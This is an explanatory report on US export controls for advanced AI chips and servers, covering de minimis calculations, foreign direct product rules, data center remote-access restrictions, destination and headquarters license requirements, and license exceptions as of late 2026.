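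A similar rule applies to chipmaking machines. BIS changed the de minimis rule in December 2024, when it also issued two new foreign direct product rules, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A single US-origin chip on the control list can now bring certain foreign-made machines under the EAR when they are headed to Macau or a D:5 country.

In the January 2025 text of BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*, the second of these provisions applied only to machines for certain companies on the Entity List. By April 2026, BIS had widened it to include machines for factories in Macau and D:5 countries, if the seller knew the factories would use them to make advanced logic or memory chips.

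The percentage limits apply to US-origin parts in the main encryption entries only if the parts qualify for License Exception ENC, which covers encryption products. For some of these parts, the finished product also must not go to an E:1 or E:2 country. A server with very little US content could therefore still be ineligible for the percentage limits because of its network card.

### Whether the computer rule reaches AI chips

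The zero-content provision that looks most relevant is § 734.4(a)(1), on high-performance computers. It applies if a foreign-made computer:

- exceeds the Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) level in ECCN 4A003.b,
- contains US-origin controlled semiconductors, other than memory, classified under ECCN 3A001, and
- is going to a "Computer Tier 3" destination, a list that includes China.

For Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the performance level is set by a different entry, 4A994.b, and the rule applies if the product contains either the semiconductor or a US-origin high-speed interconnect device.

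The performance test does not measure AI performance well. APP measures calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which scientists use for simulations, but AI models mostly use much shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300 is far faster than the H100 at AI work but much slower at 64-bit calculations, so a newer AI server can have a lower APP than an older one.

The classification condition excludes more, because most AI chips are in 3A090, a separate entry from 3A001. A server whose only controlled US chips are in 3A090 does not meet the condition. But a radiation-resistant AI chip could be in 3A001.z, one of the categories that BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* listed in the foreign direct product rule. On a literal reading, a 3A001.z chip is classified under 3A001 and could trigger the computer rule. An unrelated 3A001 chip elsewhere in the server could also trigger it.

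The April 2026 text of § 734.4 does not set the de minimis level at zero for 3A090 chips as such. BIS had written a zero-level rule for chipmaking machines, which a single chip could trigger. The November 2026 rule also amended Part 734, including by removing the foreign direct product rule for AI model weights, but BIS put its new limit on the de minimis rule in § 744.24. Saying that AI chips have "no de minimis level" without mentioning how the buyer will use them overstates the rule.

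### What the builder knows about the data center

Section 744.24 requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Because this requirement is in Part 744, it would not make a US-made accelerator controlled content under the ordinary calculation. A supplier could have built the accelerator into a foreign-made server and treated the server as outside the EAR when sending it to a country that does not itself trigger a license requirement.

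Note 2 to § 744.24(a)(1), issued by BIS, bars re-exporters and transferors from relying on the de minimis rule if they have reason to know that someone will use the foreign-made product for the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the control still applies to the US-origin chip after someone builds it into another product.

Suppose the Mexican builder sells 1,000 storage systems to a data center in Norway for $200,000 each, and each system contains a $30,000 US-made accelerator. If the data center serves only Norwegian companies, the builder can use the ordinary calculation, which gives a controlled share of zero. If the builder knows that the data center will use the accelerators to rent a restricted amount of computing power to a company in Beijing, it needs a license, and would need one even if each accelerator were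 worth 1% of the system.

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement had nominally made advanced chips controlled content almost everywhere. Note 2 restores some of that coverage for one use, which helps explain its timing.

It is less clear whose knowledge matters. Holland & Knight quotes the note as applying when re-exporters and transferors have reason to know "at any point in the chain" of development, production or use. On that reading, only the builder's own knowledge counts, whichever stage it concerns. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to knowledge at any point in the supply chain, which could mean that a distributor's knowledge prevents an innocent builder from using the de minimis rule. The first reading fits the quoted wording better, since a company can hardly obtain a license for a use it has no reason to suspect. But the builder cannot protect itself by not asking,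 because, according to Holland & Knight, BIS will presume knowledge if the data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers.

The bar does not cover every use in China. For example, Note 2 does not change the 15% result if a factory in Shanghai will use the inspection machine to check its own products.

### How the calculation goes wrong

The product's price is the easiest figure to manipulate. A $100,000 machine with a $30,000 US-made accelerator has a US share of 30%. If the builder invoices a sister company $125,000 for it, the share appears to fall to 24%, but BIS requires a fair market price, so the real share is still 30%. Adding a five-year service contract to the invoice does not change the share either, because the calculation uses only the value of the product.

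BIS's specific instructions on affiliated companies deal with prices that are too low. They prevent a US supplier from selling accelerators cheaply to its own foreign factory to reduce the apparent US content. For the finished product, a higher price is what reduces the apparent US share. An investigator who suspected that this price was inflated would have to rely on the general requirement of fair market value.

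Genuine price changes can also affect whether a machine is subject to the EAR. If a shortage raises the market price of the accelerator in the $200,000 machine from $30,000 to $55,000, the US share rises from 15% to 27.5%. The machine is then subject to the EAR when it goes to China, even though its components are the same. A discount on the machine can have the same effect. A builder that bought its accelerators two years earlier can't use their depreciated value, and it can use projected prices only while they remain consistent with its documentation.

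#### Parts that come out

BIS treats US content as incorporated into foreign equipment only if it is essential to the equipment's functioning, customarily included in its sale and re-exported with it. A spare accelerator shipped in the same crate as a machine fails this test, as does an optional card in a machine that works normally without it. Each remains a US-origin item, and the builder has to check its license requirement separately.

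A machine containing a plug-in card can pass the US-content test when it leaves the factory. But if a buyer in Shanghai later removes the card and sends it to another country, the buyer is shipping a US-origin accelerator, and the machine's 15% share of US content no longer exempts it. Products with a low share of US content are therefore attractive for diversion, since the card may be worth more to the buyer than the machine. A standard card in an easily opened slot deserves more attention than a chip soldered to a specialized board.

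#### Parts inside parts

A US-made chip may pass through several foreign factories before it reaches the final product. Suppose one company puts a $30,000 chip on a $40,000 board, a second builds the board into a $90,000 server, and a third installs the server in a $150,000 cabinet with storage and cooling equipment. The chip makes up 75% of the board's value, 33% of the server's and 20% of the cabinet's. The board and the server are over the limit for China, but the cabinet is under it.

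The companies may also disagree about what to count. The server builder received a foreign-made board, so it might argue that its server contains no US-origin part. Export lawyers call this the "second incorporation" principle. The server's US share would then be 0% instead of 33%, and that difference determines whether the server is subject to the EAR. The supplement does not address this directly. Its instruction to assess parts as received gives the argument some support, but its instruction to identify each US-origin item in the product supports counting the chip. Counting the original chip at every stage is safer. If the builder knows of a restricted data center use, the "at any point in the chain" wording in Note 2 makes the 0% figure very hard to defend.

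#### Records that nobody has to file

Before relying on the de minimis rule for foreign technology that contains US technology, a company must send BIS a one-time report and wait 30 days in case BIS objects. BIS requires no such report for hardware, so a server builder can calculate the US-made share itself and ship without showing the government its calculation.

The recordkeeping paragraph in § 734.4 requires companies to document how they determined the US share of foreign "software or technology", but it does not mention hardware. A hardware builder must still calculate the US share correctly, and without a parts list or supplier prices, it may be unable to show two years later that a machine was at 24% and not 26%. A useful file would contain the ECCN and origin of each US part, the destination, the prices on the date of sale and evidence that unaffiliated buyers paid similar amounts.

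## When a chip made abroad stays under US law

The de minimis calculation counts US-made parts, but factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. If the $350,000 server from the earlier example contained Taiwan-made accelerators instead of US-made ones, its US share would fall from 71% to 0%, and the de minimis rule would not make it subject to the EAR, even if it were shipped to Shanghai.

The foreign direct product (FDP) rules in § 734.9 can cover chips made abroad. Whether they apply depends on how a company made the item, not on where its parts came from. Mondaq calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction".

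### What counts as a direct product

A direct product is the immediate result of using a technology or a piece of software, according to BIS's *Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024). "Technology" here means information, such as chip designs and manufacturing instructions, rather than machines. A foreign-made item can qualify in either of two ways:

- **Through technology or software.** A company made the item directly from specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR. When a Taiwanese foundry makes a chip from a Californian company's design files, the chip is a direct product of those files.
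- **Through equipment.** A company made the item in a plant, or with a "major component" of a plant, that is itself a direct product of specified US-origin technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

For AI chips, the specified technology and software come from three categories of BIS's control list: electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. Some of it is sensitive, such as the design files for a 3A090 chip, which fall under ECCN 3E001. Much commercial chip-design software is less sensitive and falls under 3D991, which requires a license for few destinations. An engineer in Taiwan can therefore use this software without a license and still produce something subject to US law.

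The rules cover only "immediate" products. A chip is the immediate product of its design files, but a server containing the chip is not. The builder has to check the server's design and its factory's equipment to find out whether the server is itself a direct product. Even if it is not, the chips inside it can still be subject to the EAR.

### Why nearly every advanced chip factory qualifies

An advanced chip factory uses hundreds of machines, and one essential machine that relies on US technology can be enough to keep the factory's chips under US law. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both based in California, are among the main suppliers of machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip. KLA, also Californian, leads the market for inspection machines. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, but the light sources come from its subsidiary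 in San Diego.

A single inspection machine can bring a foundry's chips under US law, even if the foundry buys all its other equipment in Japan and Europe. A machine built outside the United States also counts if it is a direct product of specified US-origin technology. This can include the machines that Lam builds in Malaysia.

Chinese factories also use US-designed equipment, so a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes in China can be subject to the EAR. This is why BIS could warn companies worldwide about Huawei's Ascend chips. To stay outside the rules, a chipmaker would need to show, with records, that neither the chip's design nor any essential machine in the factory depended on the specified technology or software.

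Separate FDP rules cover chipmaking machines. Since December 2024, some foreign-made machines have been subject to the EAR when they go to China merely because they contain a chip made in a factory that uses US-designed equipment. According to Mondaq, these rules affect virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. But the chips a machine produces do not all become direct products just because its control system contains a US-technology chip. They are direct products only if the machine itself is a direct product of specified US-origin technology or software.

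### The rule for AI chips, clause by clause

Under § 734.9(h), the advanced computing FDP rule, an item is subject to the EAR if it meets both a product test and a destination test. The table is based on the April 2026 text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The November 2026 rule amended Part 734, but Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the worldwide destination test.

| Clause | What it covers | Example |
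|---|---|---|
| (h)(1)(i) | A listed item that a company made directly from specified technology or software | A Taiwanese foundry makes an H100 from Nvidia's design files. |
| (h)(1)(ii) | A listed item from a plant or essential machine that is itself a direct product of specified US technology or software | A Chinese foundry makes an AI chip with US-designed etching machines. |
| (h)(2)(i) | An item going anywhere in the world, or into a product that is not EAR99 | The H100 goes to a server factory in Mexico. |
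| (h)(2)(ii) | Technology for making a chip, if a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country developed it | A Chinese designer sends a chip layout to a foundry in Taiwan. |

#### The product test

The list covers everything in 3A090 and 4A090, the technology for developing or producing those items, and the hardware in seven .z paragraphs. It excludes the two .z paragraphs for encryption software. Because all of 3A090 is included, the list covers high-bandwidth memory from South Korea as well as processors from Taiwan.

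Jurisdiction can also pass from software to a foreign design and then to a chip. Suppose engineers in Germany use US design software to create a 3A090 chip. Their design files may be a direct product of the software and therefore subject to the EAR. A chip that a foundry makes from those files would then qualify too, because clause (h)(1)(i) requires the technology to be "subject to the EAR" but not to be of US origin.

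A note to the product test also applies the presumption for foundries and packaging companies, so paragraph (h) can cover even a phone processor if the foundry cannot overcome the presumption.

Nvidia's H20 is outside paragraph (h) because it is not a 3A090 item. But BIS can also bring particular foreign-made items under the EAR through § 734.9 by sending individual notices like the one Nvidia received. It can give notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the November 2024 version, does not include this power, so BIS added it later.

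#### The destination test

In November 2024, paragraph (h) covered items going to certain groups of countries, and items going into products for those countries or for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The AI Diffusion Rule replaced the list with "any location worldwide". The change matters most for a shipment between friendly countries:

| Shipment of a server with Taiwan-made H100s | November 2024 | Now |
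|---|---|---|
| To a data center in Shanghai | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR |
| To a Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway | Subject to the EAR | Subject to the EAR |
| To a Norwegian company in Norway | Outside paragraph (h) | Subject to the EAR |

The worldwide destination test matters even though the Norwegian company ordinarily needs no license, because § 744.24, which restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies, can apply only to chips that are subject to the EAR. Under the 2024 wording, a Taiwan-made server sold to a Norwegian data center could have been outside the EAR even if a company in Beijing would use it remotely. That is probably why BIS kept the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide destination test when it removed the rule's worldwide license requirement.

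The test still requires "knowledge" of where the item is going. A seller used to be able to argue that it did not know a chip was bound for China. The test now covers every destination, so the item is subject to the EAR even if the seller does not know the final country. The seller's knowledge can still affect whether it needs a license.

Clause (h)(2)(ii) is also mostly redundant now. The 2024 wording applied to listed destination countries, and Taiwan was not one of them, so BIS needed a separate clause to cover a chip layout sent from Shanghai to a Taiwanese foundry. The current wording applies worldwide and covers that layout without the clause.

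### When the finished product is EAR99

Clause (h)(2)(i) also covers a chip that someone will build into a "part," "component," "computer," or "equipment" that is "not designated EAR99". EAR99 is the label for items that are subject to the EAR but are not on the control list, such as a desk lamp from Ohio.

This wording causes no difficulty for boards and servers, because a server with a 3A090 chip falls under 4A090 or a .z paragraph and so is not EAR99. But the National Law Review says a chip also remains subject to the EAR inside any "other item".

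That is harder to reconcile with the EAR99 wording. If the $200,000 factory inspection machine from the de minimis examples contained a $30,000 Taiwan-made accelerator instead of the US-made one, and no ECCN covered the machine, it would be classified as EAR99. The machine's builder could then argue that the accelerator is no longer subject to the EAR once it is inside, because BIS's exclusion for EAR99 products would have no effect if the chip were covered regardless.

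The main problem with that argument is that the clause covers an item that is going to any location worldwide *or* into a product that is not EAR99, and either condition is enough. The accelerator met the worldwide condition when it left its factory, and nothing in paragraph (h) ends US jurisdiction when somebody installs it in a machine. In 2024, the EAR99 exclusion could determine whether a chip going to Mexico was covered if the Mexican company would build it into a machine for China. The exclusion now seems pointless because BIS then made the destination test worldwide without removing the older words.

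The definition of EAR99 is also a problem for the builder. Under § 734.3(c), the label applies only to items subject to the EAR, so a foreign-made machine outside the EAR has no designation. On a literal reading, it is therefore "not designated EAR99" and the exclusion does not apply to it.

The better reading is therefore that the accelerator stays subject to the EAR. The machine as a whole does not become subject under paragraph (h), because it is not on the list of products, but anyone who ships the machine to Shanghai also ships the accelerator. This produces an odd result:

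| Accelerator in the machine | Share of the price | Result for a shipment to China |
|---|---|---|
| US-made | 15% | The machine is outside the EAR under the de minimis rule. |
| Taiwan-made | 15% | The accelerator is still subject to the EAR and needs a license. |

The de minimis rule has no equivalent for foreign-made parts that are subject to the EAR because of how they were made. A builder could reasonably object that a Taiwanese chip should not be harder to ship than an American one. BIS could settle the point by rewriting the clause, but until it does, a company that relies on the EAR99 wording takes a considerable risk.

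### The same server with Taiwanese and Arizonan chips

TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. Suppose a company in Taiwan assembles two identical servers, each worth $350,000. Each contains eight accelerators worth $250,000 in total. One server has chips from Taiwan, and the other has finished accelerators from Arizona. Neither server has any US-made parts besides those accelerators, and both are 4A090.a items.

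The Taiwanese chips are subject to the EAR under paragraph (h) as soon as they leave the foundry, because of their Californian design files and probably also because of the foundry's equipment. They remain subject to the EAR inside the server, even though the server's US share is 0%.

The accelerators made in Arizona are subject to the EAR because they are of US origin. Paragraph (h) does not apply to them because they are not foreign-made. When they are built into a foreign-made server, the de minimis calculation gives the same controlled shares as before, 71% for China and Malaysia and 0% for Norway.

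But the server is itself a foreign-made 4A090 item, so paragraph (h) may apply to it directly. It would apply if the assembler worked from a US company's board design that falls under 4E001, the entry for the relevant computer technology. It could also apply because of essential equipment used to assemble or test the server.

| Destination | Taiwanese chips | Arizonan chips | License |
|---|---|---|---|
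| China | FDP rule | De minimis rule, and probably the FDP rule | Required for both servers |
| Malaysia | FDP rule | De minimis rule, and probably the FDP rule | Required for both, unless the US-headquarters exclusion applies |
| Norway, for a Norwegian company's own use | FDP rule | FDP rule, if the server itself qualifies | Ordinarily not required for either |

For most buyers, the chips' origin changes the legal reasoning but not the result. The result could differ only if the assembler's board design and equipment do not depend on specified US technology. In that case, the server with Arizonan chips could be outside the EAR when it goes to Norway, while the chips in the assembler's other server would still be covered. If the Norwegian owner later sent the server with Arizonan chips to Shanghai, the 71% share would bring it back under the EAR.

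A factory in Arizona may send its silicon wafers to Taiwan for packaging, which makes the finished chip's origin less clear. In a note to its rule on chipmaking machines, BIS says that producing a chip includes assembling, testing and packaging it as well as making the wafer. If the same applies to AI chips, paragraph (h) could cover a chip begun in Arizona and finished in Taiwan. The silicon would still be of US origin, so the assembler gains little by disputing where the chip was made.

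Where a shipment starts may matter more when someone applies for a license. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for "exports of certain semiconductors". Both servers would travel from Taiwan to China as re-exports, so neither would benefit if "exports" is read strictly.

### Rules that depend on the use or the customer

A product that is too slow for 3A090 can still be subject to the EAR under two other paragraphs of § 734.9. Both apply to any type of item that is a direct product of specified technology, software or equipment.

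| Rule | Products | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing, paragraph (h) | AI chips, related computers and their technology | The item is going anywhere in the world. |
| Supercomputer, paragraph (i) | Any type of item | Someone knows it will be used to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China or Macau, or will go into a part for one. |
| Entity List footnote 4, paragraph (e)(2) | Any type of item | Someone knows that a footnote 4 company is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into or help make something the company produces or orders. |

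Separate FDP rules for Russia, Belarus and Iran cover many more kinds of products.

The EAR define a supercomputer by its total calculating speed within a limited space. A system can qualify by performing 200 quadrillion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. The H20 performs about 44 trillion, so roughly 4,550 of them in that space would qualify. The supercomputer rule could then cover foreign-made network equipment and replacement parts as well as the H20s. But the rule depends on what the seller knows, and a seller of replacement parts may know very little about what else is in the building.

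Footnote 4 is a mark beside some companies' names on the Entity List. In October 2022, BIS applied the rule to 28 Chinese entities already on the list, according to Holland & Knight's *Commerce Department Rolls Out Measures To Strengthen Export Controls On China* (2022). A year later, BIS added two advanced-chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Foundries then needed a license to send those companies the chips the companies had designed.

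A sale can need a license even when the footnote 4 company is not the buyer. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry makes a one-dollar chip that regulates a server's power supply and sells it to a manufacturer in Vietnam. Paragraph (h) does not cover the chip. But if the foundry knows that the manufacturer will put it into servers that a footnote 4 company has ordered, the chip is subject to the EAR and the sale needs a license.

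### Companies that are half-owned by listed ones

A company on the Entity List can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on it. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed companies. It suspended the change for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China.

The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule would return the next day unless BIS extended the suspension. It is unconfirmed whether the rule is back in force. Readers cannot tell from the text of § 734.9, because it still contained the 50% provision in April 2026, during the suspension. A seller that has not found an official extension would be safer applying the rule.

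When the rule is in force, a seller has to add up the shares of all listed owners, direct and indirect. Suppose a company in Singapore has two listed shareholders. One owns 30% and has footnote 4 beside its name, and the other owns 25% and does not. Together they own 55%, so the company is covered. The footnote 4 rule applies to it in full, even though the only owner with that footnote holds just 30%.

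A share held through another company also counts. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a server maker, the server maker is covered even though neither it nor the holding company is on the list.

The 50% rule affects sales of advanced AI chips less than sales of other components, such as ordinary memory, network equipment and chips like the H20. A seller already needs a license to supply a 3A090 chip to a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, whether or not the company is on the Entity List. The rule could also settle cases where two owners have equal shares in a joint venture and it is hard to say which one is the ultimate parent.

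### What a supplier's certificate can tell an assembler

A server assembler usually doesn't know what design software its chip supplier used or which machines are in the foundry, so BIS publishes a model certificate in a supplement to Part 734. In the certificate, the supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR if a later transaction met the destination or customer conditions of an FDP rule. An official or designated employee of the supplier signs the certificate.

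The certificate is voluntary, and BIS says it does not consider the certificate the only step in a company's checks. It is most useful for parts that are not AI chips, such as the one-dollar power chip, because the assembler could not easily get the information elsewhere. If a footnote 4 company later orders the server, the assembler will know that the power chip is a problem. For a 3A090 chip, the destination condition now covers the whole world, so the certificate mostly confirms what the assembler could work out from the ECCN and the name of the foundry.

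The assembler still has to find out several things for itself:

- **Whether it needs a license.** This depends on the destination, the customer and the use, and the chip supplier may know none of them.
- **Whether the finished server is a direct product.** The supplier can describe how it made the chip, but not the assembler's own design files and testing equipment.
- **Whether the supplier is right.** A distributor may sign without knowing how the foundry made the chip. The certificate is only as reliable as the records behind it.

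Suppliers do not have to provide a certificate, so a missing one does not show whether an item is subject to the EAR. The model certificate is also meant for confirming that an item would be subject to the EAR, not for ruling that out. An assembler that wants to treat a part as outside the FDP rules needs separate evidence about the technology, software and equipment used to make it. That evidence is unlikely to exist for a chip from an advanced foundry.

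## Whether a re-export or a transfer needs a license

A company holding a server that is subject to the EAR may still be free to ship it. Whether it needs a license depends on several facts about the transaction, which it can check in this order:

1. **Destination:** whether BIS requires a license for this item in that country.
2. **Headquarters:** whether the item is for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
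3. **Listed parties:** whether anyone involved is on the Entity List or a similar list.
4. **End use:** whether the seller knows of a use that BIS restricts.
5. **Exceptions:** whether a license exception covers a shipment that would otherwise need a license.
6. **Review policy:** how BIS will judge an application if no exception applies.

Any of the first four checks can create a license requirement. A seller that already needs a license because of the destination should still complete the remaining checks, because a buyer's Chinese parent company can turn a likely approval into a likely refusal.

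### The destination

Section 742.6 of the EAR requires a license to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, or to transfer them within those countries. D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 lists those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 lists those under arms embargoes. The requirement excludes countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, mostly allies and partners. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, so this requirement does not apply to sales there.

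Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt, Kazakhstan and Vietnam, as well as China and Russia, among the places covered when BIS adopted this rule. BIS sometimes moves countries between groups, so a seller needs the current lists.

BIS drew up these groups for purposes other than controlling AI chips. They covered several Gulf states because of concerns about missiles, but did not cover Malaysia. Singapore is even in A:6. When BIS became worried that chips might be reaching China through Southeast Asia, it had to name the countries there separately.

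#### The five countries added in November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, a seller has also needed a license to send advanced AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

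The license requirement covers items in 3A090 and 4A090, except high-bandwidth memory, along with related .z items, software and technology, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). The rule therefore does not require a license for a South Korean manufacturer to send high-bandwidth memory to a packaging plant in Malaysia.

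Because the rule covers transfers within the five countries, it also affects servers already there. A Malaysian company that lawfully bought a server without a license in 2025 now generally needs a license to sell it to another Malaysian company.

Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule could continue under the old terms if they were completed within 30 days, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. That period ended on 19 December 2026.

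#### Buyers with a US headquarters

A sale to one of the five countries does not need a license under this rule if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The ultimate consignee is the company abroad that receives the item, not a freight forwarder or other go-between. The end user is the company that uses the item, and is often the same company as the ultimate consignee.

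In return, the seller must send BIS monthly reports under § 743.10. According to the National Law Review, each report must give:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the ECCN, down to the paragraph
- the product's name, stock number and TPP
- the quantity and the transaction date.

The report is due by the first business day of the month after the shipment. An assembler that ships a server on Wednesday 31 March 2027 has to report it the next day, while one that ships on 1 April has until 3 May. The exclusion depends on the reporting, and a company that waits until after a shipment to ask about the buyer's parent could easily miss the deadline.

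The word "or" in "ultimate consignee or end user" could make the exclusion quite broad. If a US company receives a server in Malaysia for a Malaysian company to use, then on a literal reading the exclusion applies because the consignee is headquartered in the US. The requirement to report additional end users gives this reading some support, since BIS apparently expected such users to exist. But a seller would be taking a risk if the US company had no role beyond being named on the shipping documents.

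The exclusion also does not override other export controls (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). For example, a company headquartered in California with its ultimate parent in Shenzhen appears to meet the exclusion's wording, but the seller would still need a license because of the parent.

#### The United Arab Emirates

BIS treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE) separately. In July 2026 it moved the country from D:4 to A:5, citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States. The move would ordinarily have ended the license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement and created a list, in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740, of recipients who do not need a license.

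Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) describes who was on it at the start:

- **Government agencies.** These include the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- **Two Emirati companies.** G42, an AI company, and Core42, its cloud computing business, had approval for 270 days.
- **Eight US companies and their subsidiaries.** They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

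The approval for the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS for an advisory opinion. Other private companies in the UAE can also apply, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined".

The ultimate consignee and every end user must be on the list. If Microsoft receives a server in Abu Dhabi for an unlisted Emirati company to use, the seller needs a license. An unlisted US cloud company also needs a license for its own data center there, though it could receive the same server in Malaysia without one if the seller filed the reports. The company would have a good chance of approval in the UAE, because BIS presumes it will grant those applications.

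The license requirement already covered the UAE in 2023, and BIS said in July 2026 that it was keeping the requirement. The November 2026 rule preserved it while removing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, although Holland & Knight presents the UAE requirement as new that month.

### The headquarters and ultimate parent

The headquarters rule in § 744.23(a)(3) requires a license when an advanced chip or server is "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule applies even if the item is going to a country where other buyers need no license. BIS introduced it in 2023 to stop companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries.

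The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. Suppose a Norwegian company belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to a manufacturer in Shenzhen. A seller would need a license to ship to the Norwegian company because its ultimate parent is Chinese. A seller that checks only the immediate owner might ship without one.

The rule concerns companies' headquarters, so having a Chinese founder or Chinese employees does not by itself bring a Norwegian company under it.

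#### When the Chinese company is not the recipient

A seller also has to find out whom the purchase is for. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS said "for an entity" includes a purchase made directly or indirectly by a company with a covered headquarters or parent. If a Shenzhen company buys a server through a broker in Singapore and a Malaysian company takes delivery, the headquarters rule applies even if the Shenzhen company never takes possession.

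BIS also applied these words to a company that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. That interpretation overlaps with the new controls on rented chips.

BIS said the rule had always meant this and that companies that had violated it "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data center projects "contestable". BIS's position is stronger for purchases than for remote use. In ordinary English, a server that a broker buys on a Chinese company's instructions is "for" that company. That is harder to say of a server that a Malaysian company bought for its own business and later rented out, especially since, as WilmerHale notes, BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to the EAR.

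#### Ownership that is hard to trace

A company may have no majority owner. Suppose a Chinese company owns 40% of a Malaysian company and appoints most of its directors, while hundreds of investors hold the other shares. It is not obvious whether the Chinese company is the ultimate parent.

Holland & Knight thinks a note to the new data center rule implies a broad meaning of "ultimate parent" because it requires sellers to ask about control as well as ownership. The note is in § 744.24, so it does not settle what the term means in § 744.23. But a company selling to a data center has to collect the information anyway, and would find it hard to justify ignoring it under § 744.23.

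A company's ownership can also change after it receives servers. If a Shenzhen company buys all the shares in a Norwegian company that already owns some servers, the Norwegian company still has them and the servers have not moved, so it is difficult to identify a re-export or in-country transfer that would need a license. The next server sold to the Norwegian company would need a license.

#### The uncertainty after May 2025

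BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, but left it in § 742.6 for another eighteen months. According to Mondaq's account of the UAE rule, BIS instead enforced the older requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries.

In early 2026, the regulations contained a license requirement for Norway that BIS was not enforcing. A seller that knew about the announcement could have wrongly concluded that nothing needed a license outside the older list of countries, overlooking the headquarters rule.

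In mid-2026, BIS issued guidance that the headquarters rule still applied worldwide. In July, it confirmed the older destination rule in the preamble to the UAE rule. The November rule described the headquarters rule as an existing control.

The confusion would be a weak defense for a seller that sent an H100 server to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary during those months. The published text required a license for shipments to Malaysia, and the older rules required one because the subsidiary's parent was Chinese. The seller could have concluded that no license was needed only by combining the more lenient part of each version.

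### Listed parties and restricted uses

The seller then checks everyone involved, including the purchaser, any intermediary and the end user, against the government's lists. An Entity List entry specifies which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. BIS also publishes a Denied Persons List of people and companies that have lost their export privileges, and a seller generally may not supply them with anything subject to the EAR.

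Checking names may not be enough, because the 50% ownership rule may be back in force.

Part 744 also restricts certain uses, such as in weapons of mass destruction, for some military purposes, in supercomputers in China and in the data center rentals covered by § 744.24.

The list and end-use checks matter most for chips below the 3A090 limits. Sections 742.6 and 744.23(a)(3) do not require a license to sell H20s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. The seller would still need one if the subsidiary were on the Entity List or planned to use the chips in a supercomputer in China. BIS can also impose a license requirement by letter to an individual company, as it did with Nvidia.

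### Which license exceptions remain

A seller that needs a license can check whether an exception applies. The November 2026 rule removed two exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

| License exception | What it permits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) | Sales of certain chips to Macau, D:5 countries and companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there, after notice to BIS | Available |
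| Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) | Sales of certain chips to D:1 and D:4 countries without notice | Available |
| Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Shipments to eligible manufacturers that develop, produce or store advanced chips and computers | Available |
| Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) | Sales to companies based in certain allied countries | Removed |
| Low Processing Performance (LPP) | Limited yearly amounts of computing power for one buyer | Removed |

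License exceptions NAC and ACA cover data center chips under 3A090.b and gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, but not data center chips under 3A090.a, such as the H100.

A seller that wants to use NAC notifies BIS through the agency's online filing system and waits 25 days, according to Mondaq. BIS then tells the seller whether it can go ahead. ACA requires no notice, and it also covers certain transfers inside Macau and D:5 countries. If an RTX 4090 is already lawfully in Shanghai, its owner may therefore be able to sell it to another company there without notifying BIS.

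Both exceptions require a written purchase order unless the items are commercial samples. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, other limits on license exceptions exclude countries such as Russia, Iran, Cuba and Syria.

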